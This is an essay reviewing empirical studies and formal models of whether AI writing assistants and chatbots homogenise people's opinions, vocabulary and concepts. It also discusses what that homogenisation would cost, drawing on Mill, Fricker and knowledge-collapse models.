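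Incentives probably affect how much people delegate to AI. Kaggle contestants gain from finding methods that others have missed, so they have good reason to choose the approach themselves. Someone writing a short essay for an online study gains nothing from an unusual argument. Most office emails and school assignments are perhaps more like the essay than the contest, and Burtch expects approaches to converge more in routine work.

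Sourati and colleagues found that AI rewriting preserved meaning, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that it changed meaning. Delegation doesn't explain the difference, because in both cases the AI began with a complete human text. The measures explain part of it. A cosine similarity of 0.95 between whole texts shows that they cover the same topics, but swapping "perks" and "cons" in one sentence would barely change the score. Abdulhai and colleagues also had the students' own revisions, so they could tell when a model had changed more than a person would. The kind of text matters too, since an abstract or a story has no for-or-against position to lose.

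The two findings are therefore compatible. If a resident asks a chatbot to polish her letter about the benches where her father used to sit, the letter will probably still be about the benches. It may sound more like her neighbours' letters, and she should check that its argument is still hers. If she asks only for a letter objecting to the council's plan, the chatbot will supply the reasons, and it may supply the same ones to her neighbours.

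### When AI ideas make a group more varied

AI can also have the opposite effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas. In some conditions all the examples came from people, and in others a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so.

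The human examples were the latest answers from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas could spread along a chain of 20 people, much as they do in a group. When all the examples came from people, the answers grew more alike as the chain went on. When many of the examples came from AI, the answers did not grow more alike, and they were more varied overall. The effect size was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every value in one condition exceeds every value in the other. Including only a few AI ideas made little or no difference, and originality ratings did not change in any condition.

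This is consistent with Doshi and Hauser, because the baselines differed. In that study, unassisted writers worked alone, so they could not influence one another. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw what others had written and tended to drift towards it, and ideas from outside the group interrupted the drift. AI may well reduce variety when it replaces independent thought and increase it when it replaces copying from other people.

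The participants also saw the AI's ideas mixed with other people's and had to write their own, whereas a chatbot user may ask for an answer and keep it. The task was short and playful, and the AI ideas came from ChatGPT-3.5. No chain relied on AI examples alone, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if people all consulted the same chatbot instead of looking at one another's ideas.

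## Do people take over the concepts and views of the systems they use?

A resident can send the council a letter that a chatbot half wrote without changing how she thinks about her street. To find out whether AI changes people as well as their texts, researchers have to measure what people think, say or judge when no AI is supplying the words. Several have done so, but mostly within minutes of people using the AI, and they have tested opinions and vocabulary much more than the categories people use.

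### Opinions after writing with an assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favour social media for one group and criticise it for another.

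People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue for the view in its suggestions. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had seen favourable suggestions said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size was 0.22 for favourable suggestions and 0.19 in the other direction for critical ones, both small by convention.

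Most participants did much of the writing themselves, and they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Few noticed the assistant's slant, and even when it went against their own view, only 30% called the suggestions unbalanced. The slant affected their posts from the first sentence instead of building up as they read more arguments, so Jakesch and colleagues doubt that persuasion by argument explains the whole effect. Another possible explanation is that people infer their opinions partly from what they have just written.

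The task took about six minutes and used a topic chosen because few people have fixed views about it. The slant was much stronger than one would expect from an ordinary chatbot, since 86% of the full sentences the system suggested supported the intended side.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) extended this work to more divisive questions, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments. Those who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who did not. The shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so this group, if anything, should have started further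 from the AI's position. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

The average opinion can shift without people becoming more alike. If everyone moves half a point in the same direction, they differ as much as before. They become more alike only if those furthest from the AI's position move furthest. For example, if each person moves a quarter of the way towards it, two people who were 2 points apart end up 1.5 points apart. The average shifts do not show which happened. Some convergence seems likely when everyone sees the same slant, because people already at the AI's end of the scale cannot move further towards it. But Jakesch and colleagues' two assistants pushed their users in opposite directions, so the effect on a population depends on whether the products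 people use lean the same way. The comparisons with opinion surveys suggest that they often do.

### Judgements learnt from an algorithm

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on simpler judgements with 1,401 people. In one, participants saw twelve faces for half a second and decided whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. Because the participants' answers were inconsistent, the program could predict them better by choosing the slightly more common answer more often than they did.

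New participants then did the task with this program. They judged each group of faces before they saw the program's answer, so they could not copy it. Their share of "more sad" answers still rose from 49.9% beforehand to 61.4% in the last block of trials. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. The program's stronger bias explains part of the difference, and the belief that it was an AI explains another part. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the same program was a person, the share reached only 55.3%.

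People also learn from accurate systems. In a task about moving dots, an algorithm that was always right reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. As people's judgments become more accurate, they usually become more alike, and few would object to that kind of convergence.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether people take over a system's category. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. They then asked 100 people to choose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. After participants saw the generated images, they chose the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to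 27.3%.

The images changed who seemed like a typical financial manager, much as "oak" is the typical tree for language models. They did not change what counts as a financial manager. Some participants may have taken the images as a hint about the expected answer. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these biases last.

### Words that outlast the conversation

Researchers can study people outside the laboratory through unscripted speech, since nobody can paste a chatbot's words into it. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged spontaneous for words that early versions of ChatGPT favoured, such as "delve".

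To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, the study used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words ChatGPT did not favour. Before ChatGPT's release, this mix had followed the same trend as "delve". In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than the mix 13 to 18 months after the release, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. The rise was 9% in a general sample of podcasts, and in sports podcasts the word became slightly less common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, but only 13 of these increases were statistically clear.

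"Delve" later fell to 15% below the mix, by which time people had begun to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and newer GPT models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. Evidently people can stop using a model's words once they notice them, but they do not notice every one.

*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise in talks at machine-learning conferences, where speakers may be reading from notes. Even when a podcast guest speaks spontaneously, researchers cannot tell from the recording where the guest learnt a word. The guest might have picked up "delve" from a colleague who uses ChatGPT, in which case the model's vocabulary would still have spread, but indirectly.

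Yakura and colleagues had 496 native English speakers play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. The participants then did three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

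Because the words were random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the participants were describing the pictures for a future player, so some may have kept "mug" because it was the game's established name, not because they preferred it. Three minutes is also a short time to remember a word.

### Does the sameness last?

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), 460 people did three rounds of practice at finding creative uses for everyday objects. One group worked alone, another saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and a third saw seven strategies for finding ideas. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and did a final round without help.

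People who had seen ready-made ideas were about as varied in the last round as people who had always worked alone. But those who had seen strategies produced less original ideas, which were more alike both within one person's list and across the group. This suggests that people may take over a system's categories, because a strategy is a way of dividing up a problem rather than an answer to it. Users may forget a chatbot's particular ideas but keep its framework. The effect may not be specific to AI, though. GPT-4o's strategies came from SCAMPER, an established brainstorming technique, and there was no comparison group that learnt it from a book or a teacher. The comparison across the group also relied on 150 simulated samples of ideas, so its precision is hard to judge.

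In a longer study, *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students, about half of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days. These students outperformed the others while they had ChatGPT, but lost that advantage on the seventh day, when everyone worked without it. Their ideas still remained more alike. In a follow-up a month later, the average cosine similarity was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others, although the groups had started almost equal (0.35 and 0.36).

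A difference of 0.06 between two groups of about 30, on one task about uses for a sponge, needs replication. Some students may also have kept using ChatGPT during the month, in which case the follow-up did not measure whether the effect lasts after people stop using it.

### When people and models cannot agree on a name

If people adopted a model's way of seeing things as easily as they adopted the word "mug", a person and a chatbot working together should soon settle on shared names. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested this with tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. One partner described a figure, and the other had to pick it out from a grid of ten. They swapped roles and continued for 50 rounds, so each figure came up five times. The first experiment had 109 student participants and used GPT-5 as the AI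 partner.

| Pair | Correct the first time through | Correct the fifth time | Words per description by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

Pairs of people quickly agreed on short comparisons such as "the ice skater", while pairs of GPT-5 copies settled on long, heavily geometric descriptions. Mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 improved, but the overlap between their successive descriptions of the same figure rose only from about 0.23 to 0.30, compared with 0.43 for two people. Neither partner took over the other's names much.

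Part of the problem was that GPT-5, when describing figures to a person, was no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed. In a second experiment, with 142 participants, Jones and colleagues told it to use short comparisons, as people do. Mixed pairs then sent messages about as short as those of human pairs, but they still made more mistakes and shared fewer words. The researchers suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions.

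Everyone already knows what the mug in Yakura and colleagues' game is, so adopting a word for it takes no effort, whereas a name for a tangram works only for someone who can see the figure that way. People may therefore pick up a model's word for a familiar thing much more readily than they learn to see an unfamiliar one as the model describes it. Fifty rounds with one model cannot rule out slower convergence, but they are evidence that it isn't automatic.

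### From shared words to shared concepts

The worry about vocabulary depends on an inference from the words people use to how they sort things. Anyone who seriously uses a word such as "walkable" has to sort streets into those that are and those that aren't. If millions of people learn their words for streets from the same few models, they may also learn to sort streets the same way.

People who adopt a word don't always adopt a new concept with it. Someone who switches from "cup" to "mug" may sort crockery as before. People can also share a word without sharing a concept, as did the participants who had several different concepts of a finch. A change in concepts is more likely when the word introduces a distinction that the speaker did not make before. A resident who learns "step-free access" from a chatbot, for example, may start to notice kerbs. Words such as "mug" and "delve" are unlikely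 to have that kind of effect.

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a more basic doubt in 1974, when he argued that the idea of wholly separate conceptual schemes makes no sense. People with a completely different scheme would speak a language that we could not translate at all. But we take sounds or marks to be a language because we can translate a good deal of them, so we could never recognise such a scheme if we met one. Denson sets out this argument and applies it to language models in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*.

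Partial differences are easier to understand, but only against a background of agreement. We need some idea of what a stranger believes to understand her words, and we need to understand her words to find out what she believes, so we have to start by assuming that she agrees with us about most things. Even then, it may be unclear whether a remaining difference is one of concept or belief. If a neighbour denies that a well-lit street is safe, she may mean something different by "safe", or she may know something about the street that we don't.

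Denson criticises Fazi's proposal that a language model, which has no senses, builds a self-contained world out of relations between words. Denson objects that we can understand what models write, and that we recognise their errors only because most of their output concerns the world we live in. That output also derives from the writing of people who live in it. Fazi replies in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that the errors are errors only to the human reader. A model continues text according to its own internal relations, so people and models share tokens but not an account of what exists. Fazi denies that this leads to relativism, and notes that Thomas Kuhn, one of the philosophers Davidson criticised, later described such mismatches as local differences in classification that still allow communication.

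Neither Denson's view nor Fazi's suggests that users will adopt an alien conceptual scheme from a model. If Denson is right, models pass on descriptions of a world that people already share, and the concern is which descriptions the models repeat most. If Fazi is right, users interpret a model's words through their own concepts, which should make the model's scheme harder to adopt.

The homogenisation claim requires only that people who understand one another sort some things differently, which is much less than having separate schemes. Suppose residents have three concepts of a good street, in equal numbers. Two residents chosen at random share a concept with probability $3 \times (1/3)^2$, or 33%. If chatbots draw some residents towards one concept until the split is 60/20/20, the probability rises to $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2$, or 44%. The residents have become more alike, even though they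 could all understand one another from the start. The calculation would be the same if we described the three groups as having different beliefs about streets instead of different concepts.

### How to test for a change in categories

None of these experiments measured that probability before and after people used AI. The financial-manager task compared judgements before and after, but participants could only pick who seemed most typical from six preset choices.

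A direct test could use Marti and colleagues' similarity questions, such as whether a market street is more like a park or a car park. Several hundred people would answer each question twice, as in that study. Researchers would then randomly assign them to discuss the topic regularly for some months with one chatbot, a different chatbot, other people, or no one. Everyone would answer the questions again at the end, and once more after a month without AI. The researchers would also ask the chatbots the same questions.

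If users adopt a model's concepts, two users of the same chatbot should become more likely to share a concept, and their answers should move towards that chatbot's. The groups who talk to other people are needed because any conversation can make people more alike, as happened in the chains of human ideas in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment. Participants should also sort streets into their own categories, because fixed questions could miss a category they had stopped using.

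## How much would it matter if people came to share one way of describing the world?

Suppose an experiment of this kind found that people who talk to the same chatbot end up with the same concepts. Whether that would be a loss depends on what the shared concepts let people do and what they leave out. Two examples help test the arguments. One is the concept of sexual harassment, which American women named in the 1970s. The other is an invented case in which a council counts how many people sit on each bench in an hour and calls the benches with low counts "underused".

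### What a shared category makes possible

In the mid-1970s, a professor in Cornell University's department of nuclear physics subjected an employee, Carmita Wood, to what people now call sexual harassment. The stress made her ill, and she resigned. Romdenh-Romluc (2017), in *Hermeneutical injustice and the problem of authority*, recounts that Wood then applied for unemployment benefits but could not explain to the claims investigator why she had left after eight years, and lost her claim. With a shared concept of sexual harassment, she could have explained why. Legislators can also write a rule against something that has a name, and researchers can count and compare cases across workplaces.

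This argument for sharing assumes that people apply the category to roughly the same cases, and that it picks out something important to the people it describes. Both assumptions are broadly true of sexual harassment. With the benches, the first holds, since anyone can count sitters, but the second fails for the resident who sits once a week where her father used to sit, because her visit is counted like anyone else's.

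Shared categories also help people correct errors. If two surveyors count sitters and get 4 and 11, they know to check. But people can catch one another's mistakes only if they don't all make the same ones. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) simulates people who judge one after another whether online information is credible, with help from an AI that is right 85% of the time. A crowd with mixed levels of trust in the AI reached the right consensus 85% of the time when everyone saw the same prediction, and 99% of the time when each person saw an independent prediction of the same quality. People can therefore gain from sharing a concept while still needing separate evidence about how it applies, but a chatbot that everyone consults supplies both the concept and the evidence.

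### Partial truths

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for differences of opinion in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), but he did not value disagreement for its own sake. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and thought one could almost measure human well-being by the number and importance of the truths that nobody contests any more.

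Until then, Mill argued, people need dissent. He thought that popular opinions on matters people cannot settle with their senses are often true but seldom the whole truth, that dissenting opinions usually contain some of the missing part, and that most people are too one-sided to find it for themselves. They will therefore hear the missing part only if someone else argues for it.

In Wood's day, people could describe a professor's behaviour as flirting, which was true of some behaviour but left out the kind that drove women from their jobs. Women who had experienced it supplied the missing part of the truth, and by Mill's standard the wide agreement that followed was a gain. The council's count is also true but incomplete, because it omits something the resident knows. Mill feared "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth more than open conflict between half-truths. The worry is that memory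 will drop out of debates about streets in the same quiet way, even if nobody intends it.

Mill also saw a drawback in agreeing on the truth. People who never have to defend a belief may lose their grasp of what it means, so he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents. A chatbot could be a good substitute, since it can argue almost any side on request. But Mill complained that people who learn only from teachers and books don't have to hear both sides, and neither do people who learn from a chatbot.

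### Does diversity beat ability?

Grimmett reports a warning from Sourati and colleagues that homogenisation could reduce humanity's collective wisdom. The best-known formal support for this kind of claim is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They found that a team drawn at random from a large, diverse pool of problem-solvers typically did better than a team of the best individuals.

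Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*. They arranged 2,000 possible answers in a ring and gave each a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver has three different numbers up to 12, such as 12, 4 and 5. It checks the answer 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4 places, then 5, and repeats the cycle until none of the three jumps helps. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck. Over 1,000 runs, teams of nine randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best. The best solvers tended to have the same numbers, so they got stuck in the same places.

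*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a smaller example of the mechanism. Four answers, A to D, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. One solver can turn A into B and C into D, but gets stuck at B. Another can only turn B into C. The first is better on its own, with an average result of 0.75 against 0.69. But two copies of it starting from A get stuck at B, while the two different solvers together go from A to B to C to D.

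Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which is the target of the main criticism of their work. Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that it does little more than restate its premises, which are that no solver always finds the best answer, that any answer short of the best can be improved by some solver, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. A large enough random group will contain every kind of solver and so always succeed. The "best" group consists of copies of a single solver, which sometimes fails. In Thompson's illustration, fifty solvers drawn at random from six types beat the fifty best out of 10,000, because the fifty best are all the same type.

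The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, but it also has problems. Thompson found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random team, and attributed the random teams' success to randomness rather than diversity. Grim and colleagues point out that the best solvers on a random landscape are mostly lucky, since the same numbers are unlikely to do well on another random landscape. On slightly smoother landscapes, where skill carries over better, teams of the best solvers won. Random teams won again when the solvers could draw on a wider range of numbers. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models do not reliably show when.

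The assumption on Romaniega's list that matters more for this question is that all the solvers agree on how good each answer is. The model is therefore about different methods of reaching a shared goal. It would give residents who all wanted to minimise accidents some reason to welcome different ways of looking for a solution. It has no bearing on whether memory should count in judging a bench, or on whether a professor's conduct was harmless, because in those cases people disagree about what makes one answer better than another.

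A different simulation suggests that the location of differences within a network matters. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that groups did best in the long run when neighbours had similar knowledge, because different parts of the network then kept different knowledge. A city could benefit similarly if people within each district shared an understanding of streets that differed from other districts'. A chatbot used in every district would tend to erase those differences.

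### Lacking a concept for one's own experience

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses Wood's case as an example of hermeneutical injustice. As Romdenh-Romluc explains it, a person suffers this injustice when her culture lacks the concepts to make sense of some part of her experience, this gap harms her, and it exists because her social group has had too little power to create and spread meanings. The last condition separates injustice from bad luck. A patient with an illness that no doctor has yet identified also lacks a concept he needs, but unequal power need not be the cause.

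Fricker's argument is a case for sharing concepts as well as for difference. Romdenh-Romluc notes that, according to the philosopher Mason, Wood understood perfectly well what had happened to her and lacked only a way to get others to understand it. On this reading, a concept that only women shared would not have won her claim, because the investigator also had to accept it and the law had to include it. The remedy was a common category made by the people it described.

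The bench example meets these conditions only in part. The resident has words for grief and memory, but the council's form has no place for them. Whether that is an injustice in Fricker's sense depends on whether people like her had less say than others over what went on the form. Romdenh-Romluc also argues that Fricker's account seems to require everyone else to adopt a marginalised group's description of its own experience, which is a problem because some American teenagers, for example, describe themselves as vampires. When a group's category is missing, others have good reason to hear the group out, but not always to adopt the category.

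A current chatbot could have given Wood the words she needed in seconds, and putting common categories within everyone's reach is a large benefit. But a chatbot trained on the writing of 1970 might well have described the professor as flirting. New concepts have to start somewhere else. Wendy Sanford, another of Fricker's examples, learnt in a 45-minute discussion with other women that what she had blamed herself for was a condition they shared, now called postnatal depression. If people take such experiences to a chatbot instead of to one another, some of these discussions may never happen. Rios-Sialer similarly fears that people whose models offer too little diversity will become less able to interpret their own experiences.

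### Do small losses build up?

A view that becomes slightly rarer is still available to anyone who looks for it. The more serious claim is that each loss leads to the next. Suppose 20% of all text about streets treats them as places of memory. In each round, people and a model write half the new text each, and this text replaces the old. People mention memory as often as the text they have been reading, and the model mentions it a quarter as often. The share of text about memory after one round is then

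$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 20\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5\% = 12.5\%.$$

Each further round multiplies the share by 0.625, which gives 7.8% and then 4.9%. The table also shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People repeat what they read | 12.5% | 7.8% | 4.9% | Vanishes |
| People always give memory 20% of their own text | 12.5% | 11.6% | 11.4% | Settles at 11.4% |
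| People seek memory out and give it 1.75 times its current share | 20% | 20% | 20% | Stays at 20% |
| People repeat what they read, but old text stays and each round adds a tenth | 19.3% | 18.7% | 18.0% | Halves every 20 rounds |

The collapse therefore happens only if people write only what they have read, and whether they do depends on the view. Each generation of wheelchair users learns from experience that kerbs are obstacles, so there will always be people who can write about this without having read it. But if a local custom survives only in a few old documents, people have to read about it to know of it.

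There is some evidence for both kinds of protection. In *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), a study of 16 people, only one participant chose a model's standard output when offered more varied alternatives. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that people's incentives affected how diverse their AI-assisted texts were, and that much of the recovered diversity came from their own edits. On fresh human sources, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks repeatedly revised stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

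People may also work things out for themselves when an AI's answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which easy copying from an AI did not leave the population better off overall, unless people whose copied answer failed went back and worked it out themselves. This safeguard works better for a program that crashes than for a missing category, because nothing visibly fails when an answer about streets leaves out memory. Text written by people is not always independent of AI either. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who gets a list of the best films from ChatGPT and then writes the article unaided. A detector of AI text would not flag the article, even though the model chose the films.

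### Two models of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models people who, unlike those in the toy case, can choose their source. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample, or do neither. AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which excludes more than two fifths of the curve. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the latest 100 samples. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so rare ideas become more valuable as people neglect them, and people gradually notice this.

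Peterson measures the gap between the true curve $p$ and the public one $q$ by the Hellinger distance,

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\int\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2dx},$$

which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI was no cheaper than other sources, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half price. The paper describes the last as 3.2 times further from the truth, but on these figures it is about 4.4 times.

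The spiral depends on Peterson's assumption that every ten rounds a new generation takes existing public knowledge to be all there is, and the AI's range shrinks to match. Without this step, the tails become thinner but the loss does not keep growing. The loss is also small when AI omits only ideas more than two standard deviations from the middle, and people who learn quickly what rare ideas are worth can offset a large discount. Peterson chose these values rather than estimating them from data. Chatbots offer a narrower range of claims than web search, but the gap is modest for the best model tested, which gives little reason to assume that AI leaves out two fifths of what is known.

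Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a different route, in which people stop producing knowledge. Someone who works through a problem gets an answer and usually also adds a little to what everyone knows. Good AI advice removes much of the reason to make the effort, and the public contribution disappears with it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, sketch the process in one equation:

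$$G' = (1-\delta)G + \lambda e.$$

$G$ is the stock of general knowledge now and $G'$ is the stock in the next period. A share $\delta$ of the stock decays each period, and people's effort $e$ adds to it at a rate $\lambda$. The stock is stable when $G = \lambda e/\delta$, so if people permanently halve their effort, the stock eventually falls by half.

Collapse therefore requires people to cut their effort sharply as AI improves, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how much people actually cut it. Kallel and El Louadi discuss the most relevant data, which show that questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working things out in public, or moved the same work to private chats. AI could also free people for harder problems whose solutions add more to public knowledge. In the model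 by Acemoglu and colleagues, improving how people pool what they learn always makes society better off, and it is a more practical remedy than making AI less accurate.

### The lock-in hypothesis

People may also become confident in a shared mistake. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this can happen when AI and its users learn from each other. In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number, and each gets a new, imperfect measurement every round. An AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each a weight $\lambda_1$, and reports the result. Each person then adds the report to their own evidence with a weight $\lambda_2$, treating it as independent even though it partly repeats what they told the AI earlier.

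With $N-1$ people and one AI, the outcome depends on the product $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, which is how much an opinion's influence grows or shrinks on its way from the people to the AI and back. If the product is below 1, that influence fades and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the influence grows exponentially while measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors get locked in. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both just over 0.1. The researchers note that people may trust a large group's opinion less than a friend's, so having many users does not necessarily cause lock-in.

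In the model, the AI has no evidence of its own, and people never talk to one another or check facts elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities not derived from human data could work against the model's result. The model is also about a question with a true answer, so it applies more directly to false beliefs than to categories.

The team then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano. Each held an opinion taken from the online forum r/ChangeMyView and consulted an authority that had read everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. But the same language model played the authority and all 100 people, so its tendencies may explain the result as much as the loop does.

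To study real users, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a year-long record of a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. They arranged the concepts in the conversations in a tree and counted two concepts as far apart if the smallest branch containing both was large. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of the three version changes they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, though only two results were statistically clear.

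A gradual shift in who used the site would not easily explain a sudden change. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways and may attract different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The data also do not show that the new versions had learnt from preferences shaped by earlier AI use, which a feedback loop would require.

### Print, schooling and broadcasting

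Earlier technologies and institutions also made people more alike, with mixed results. Printing helped standardise spelling and national languages, but it also let dissenters spread their pamphlets. Peterson mentions Yeh Meng-te, a twelfth-century Chinese scholar who complained that books had stopped people memorising and comparing texts, so errors were repeated. Nineteenth-century French state schools taught in French and discouraged Breton and Occitan. Their pupils could deal with officials and find work anywhere in the country, but many of their descendants no longer spoke Breton or Occitan.

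In the 1950s and 1960s, Peterson notes, American radio became more local and varied, with stations for ethnic minorities and unusual musical tastes. Critics after the Second World War had feared that a handful of television channels would make everyone the same. After the "payola" scandals, in which record companies had paid disc jockeys to play their songs, regulations moved the choice of music from many disc jockeys to central music directors. Radio technology stayed the same, so the degree of standardisation depended heavily on who chose the content.

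With chatbots, that choice is unusually concentrated. *Narrowing the Horizon* warns that when a few systems distribute most knowledge, the mostly private companies behind them gain influence over which issues people consider important. *RAG Collapse* points out that writers who all rely on Google's top results also produce similar articles, but that AI makes such derivative text far cheaper. Developers also train new models partly on text that earlier models helped to write, whereas a textbook did not change in response to what its pupils wrote.

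The standardisation may also be harder to notice than television's, because chatbot users rarely see one another's answers, whereas television viewers knew that their neighbours had watched the same programme. AI can also make foreign material look local. In *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a writer in Bergen describes searching in Norwegian for help installing a dryer. Most of the results, apparently machine-translated, assumed a gas dryer, which Norwegians do not use. That mistake was easy to spot because the instructions were useless, but a foreign idea of what makes a good street might fit Bergen well enough that nobody would question it.

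AI has one advantage over older media. Unlike a television viewer in 1955, a chatbot user can ask what an answer left out, and developers could train chatbots to mention omissions without being asked.

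## What can a choice between answers reveal about a person?

Before developers can get a chatbot to mention what its answers leave out, they have to learn what people find missing. Their main evidence is preference data, which usually records people's choices among two to four answers to a prompt. For Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, people chose one of four answers, continued the conversation and chose again at each turn. To train on such a choice, developers usually split it into three pairs, each matching the chosen answer with one of the rejected ones.

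PRISM used ratings instead. Participants typed their own opening question, and Kirk and colleagues showed them up to four answers from different models. Participants scored each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that didn't display the number, and the highest-rated model continued the conversation.

Suppose a resident asks what makes a good street, sees answers about safety, accessibility, greenery and comfort, and picks safety. We can tell from her choice that she ranked safety above the other three, but not whether she would have preferred an answer about memory, whether she would choose the same tomorrow, or whether she wanted something else before she got used to chatbots.

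### People choose only among what they see

The first gap is easy to see in the mathematics of a reward model. Suppose an answer's score depends on how much it says about safety, $s$, and about memory, $m$, with weights $w_s$ and $w_m$. In the Bradley-Terry model, a choice between two answers then depends on

$$r(A)-r(B) = w_s\,(s_A-s_B) + w_m\,(m_A-m_B).$$

If no candidate answer mentions memory, the last term is 0 in every comparison. Any value of $w_m$ then fits the data equally well, no matter how many people take part. The reward model will still score an answer about memory, but no choice in the data supports that score.

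Treating the resident as if she could have chosen any answer would be worse, because her choice would then look like a preference for safety over memory. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines this mistake in robots that learn from human feedback but assume the person chose from a different set of options than she really did. The mistake can do severe damage when the best option was in the set the robot assumed but not in the real one, though in some conditions it does no harm on average.

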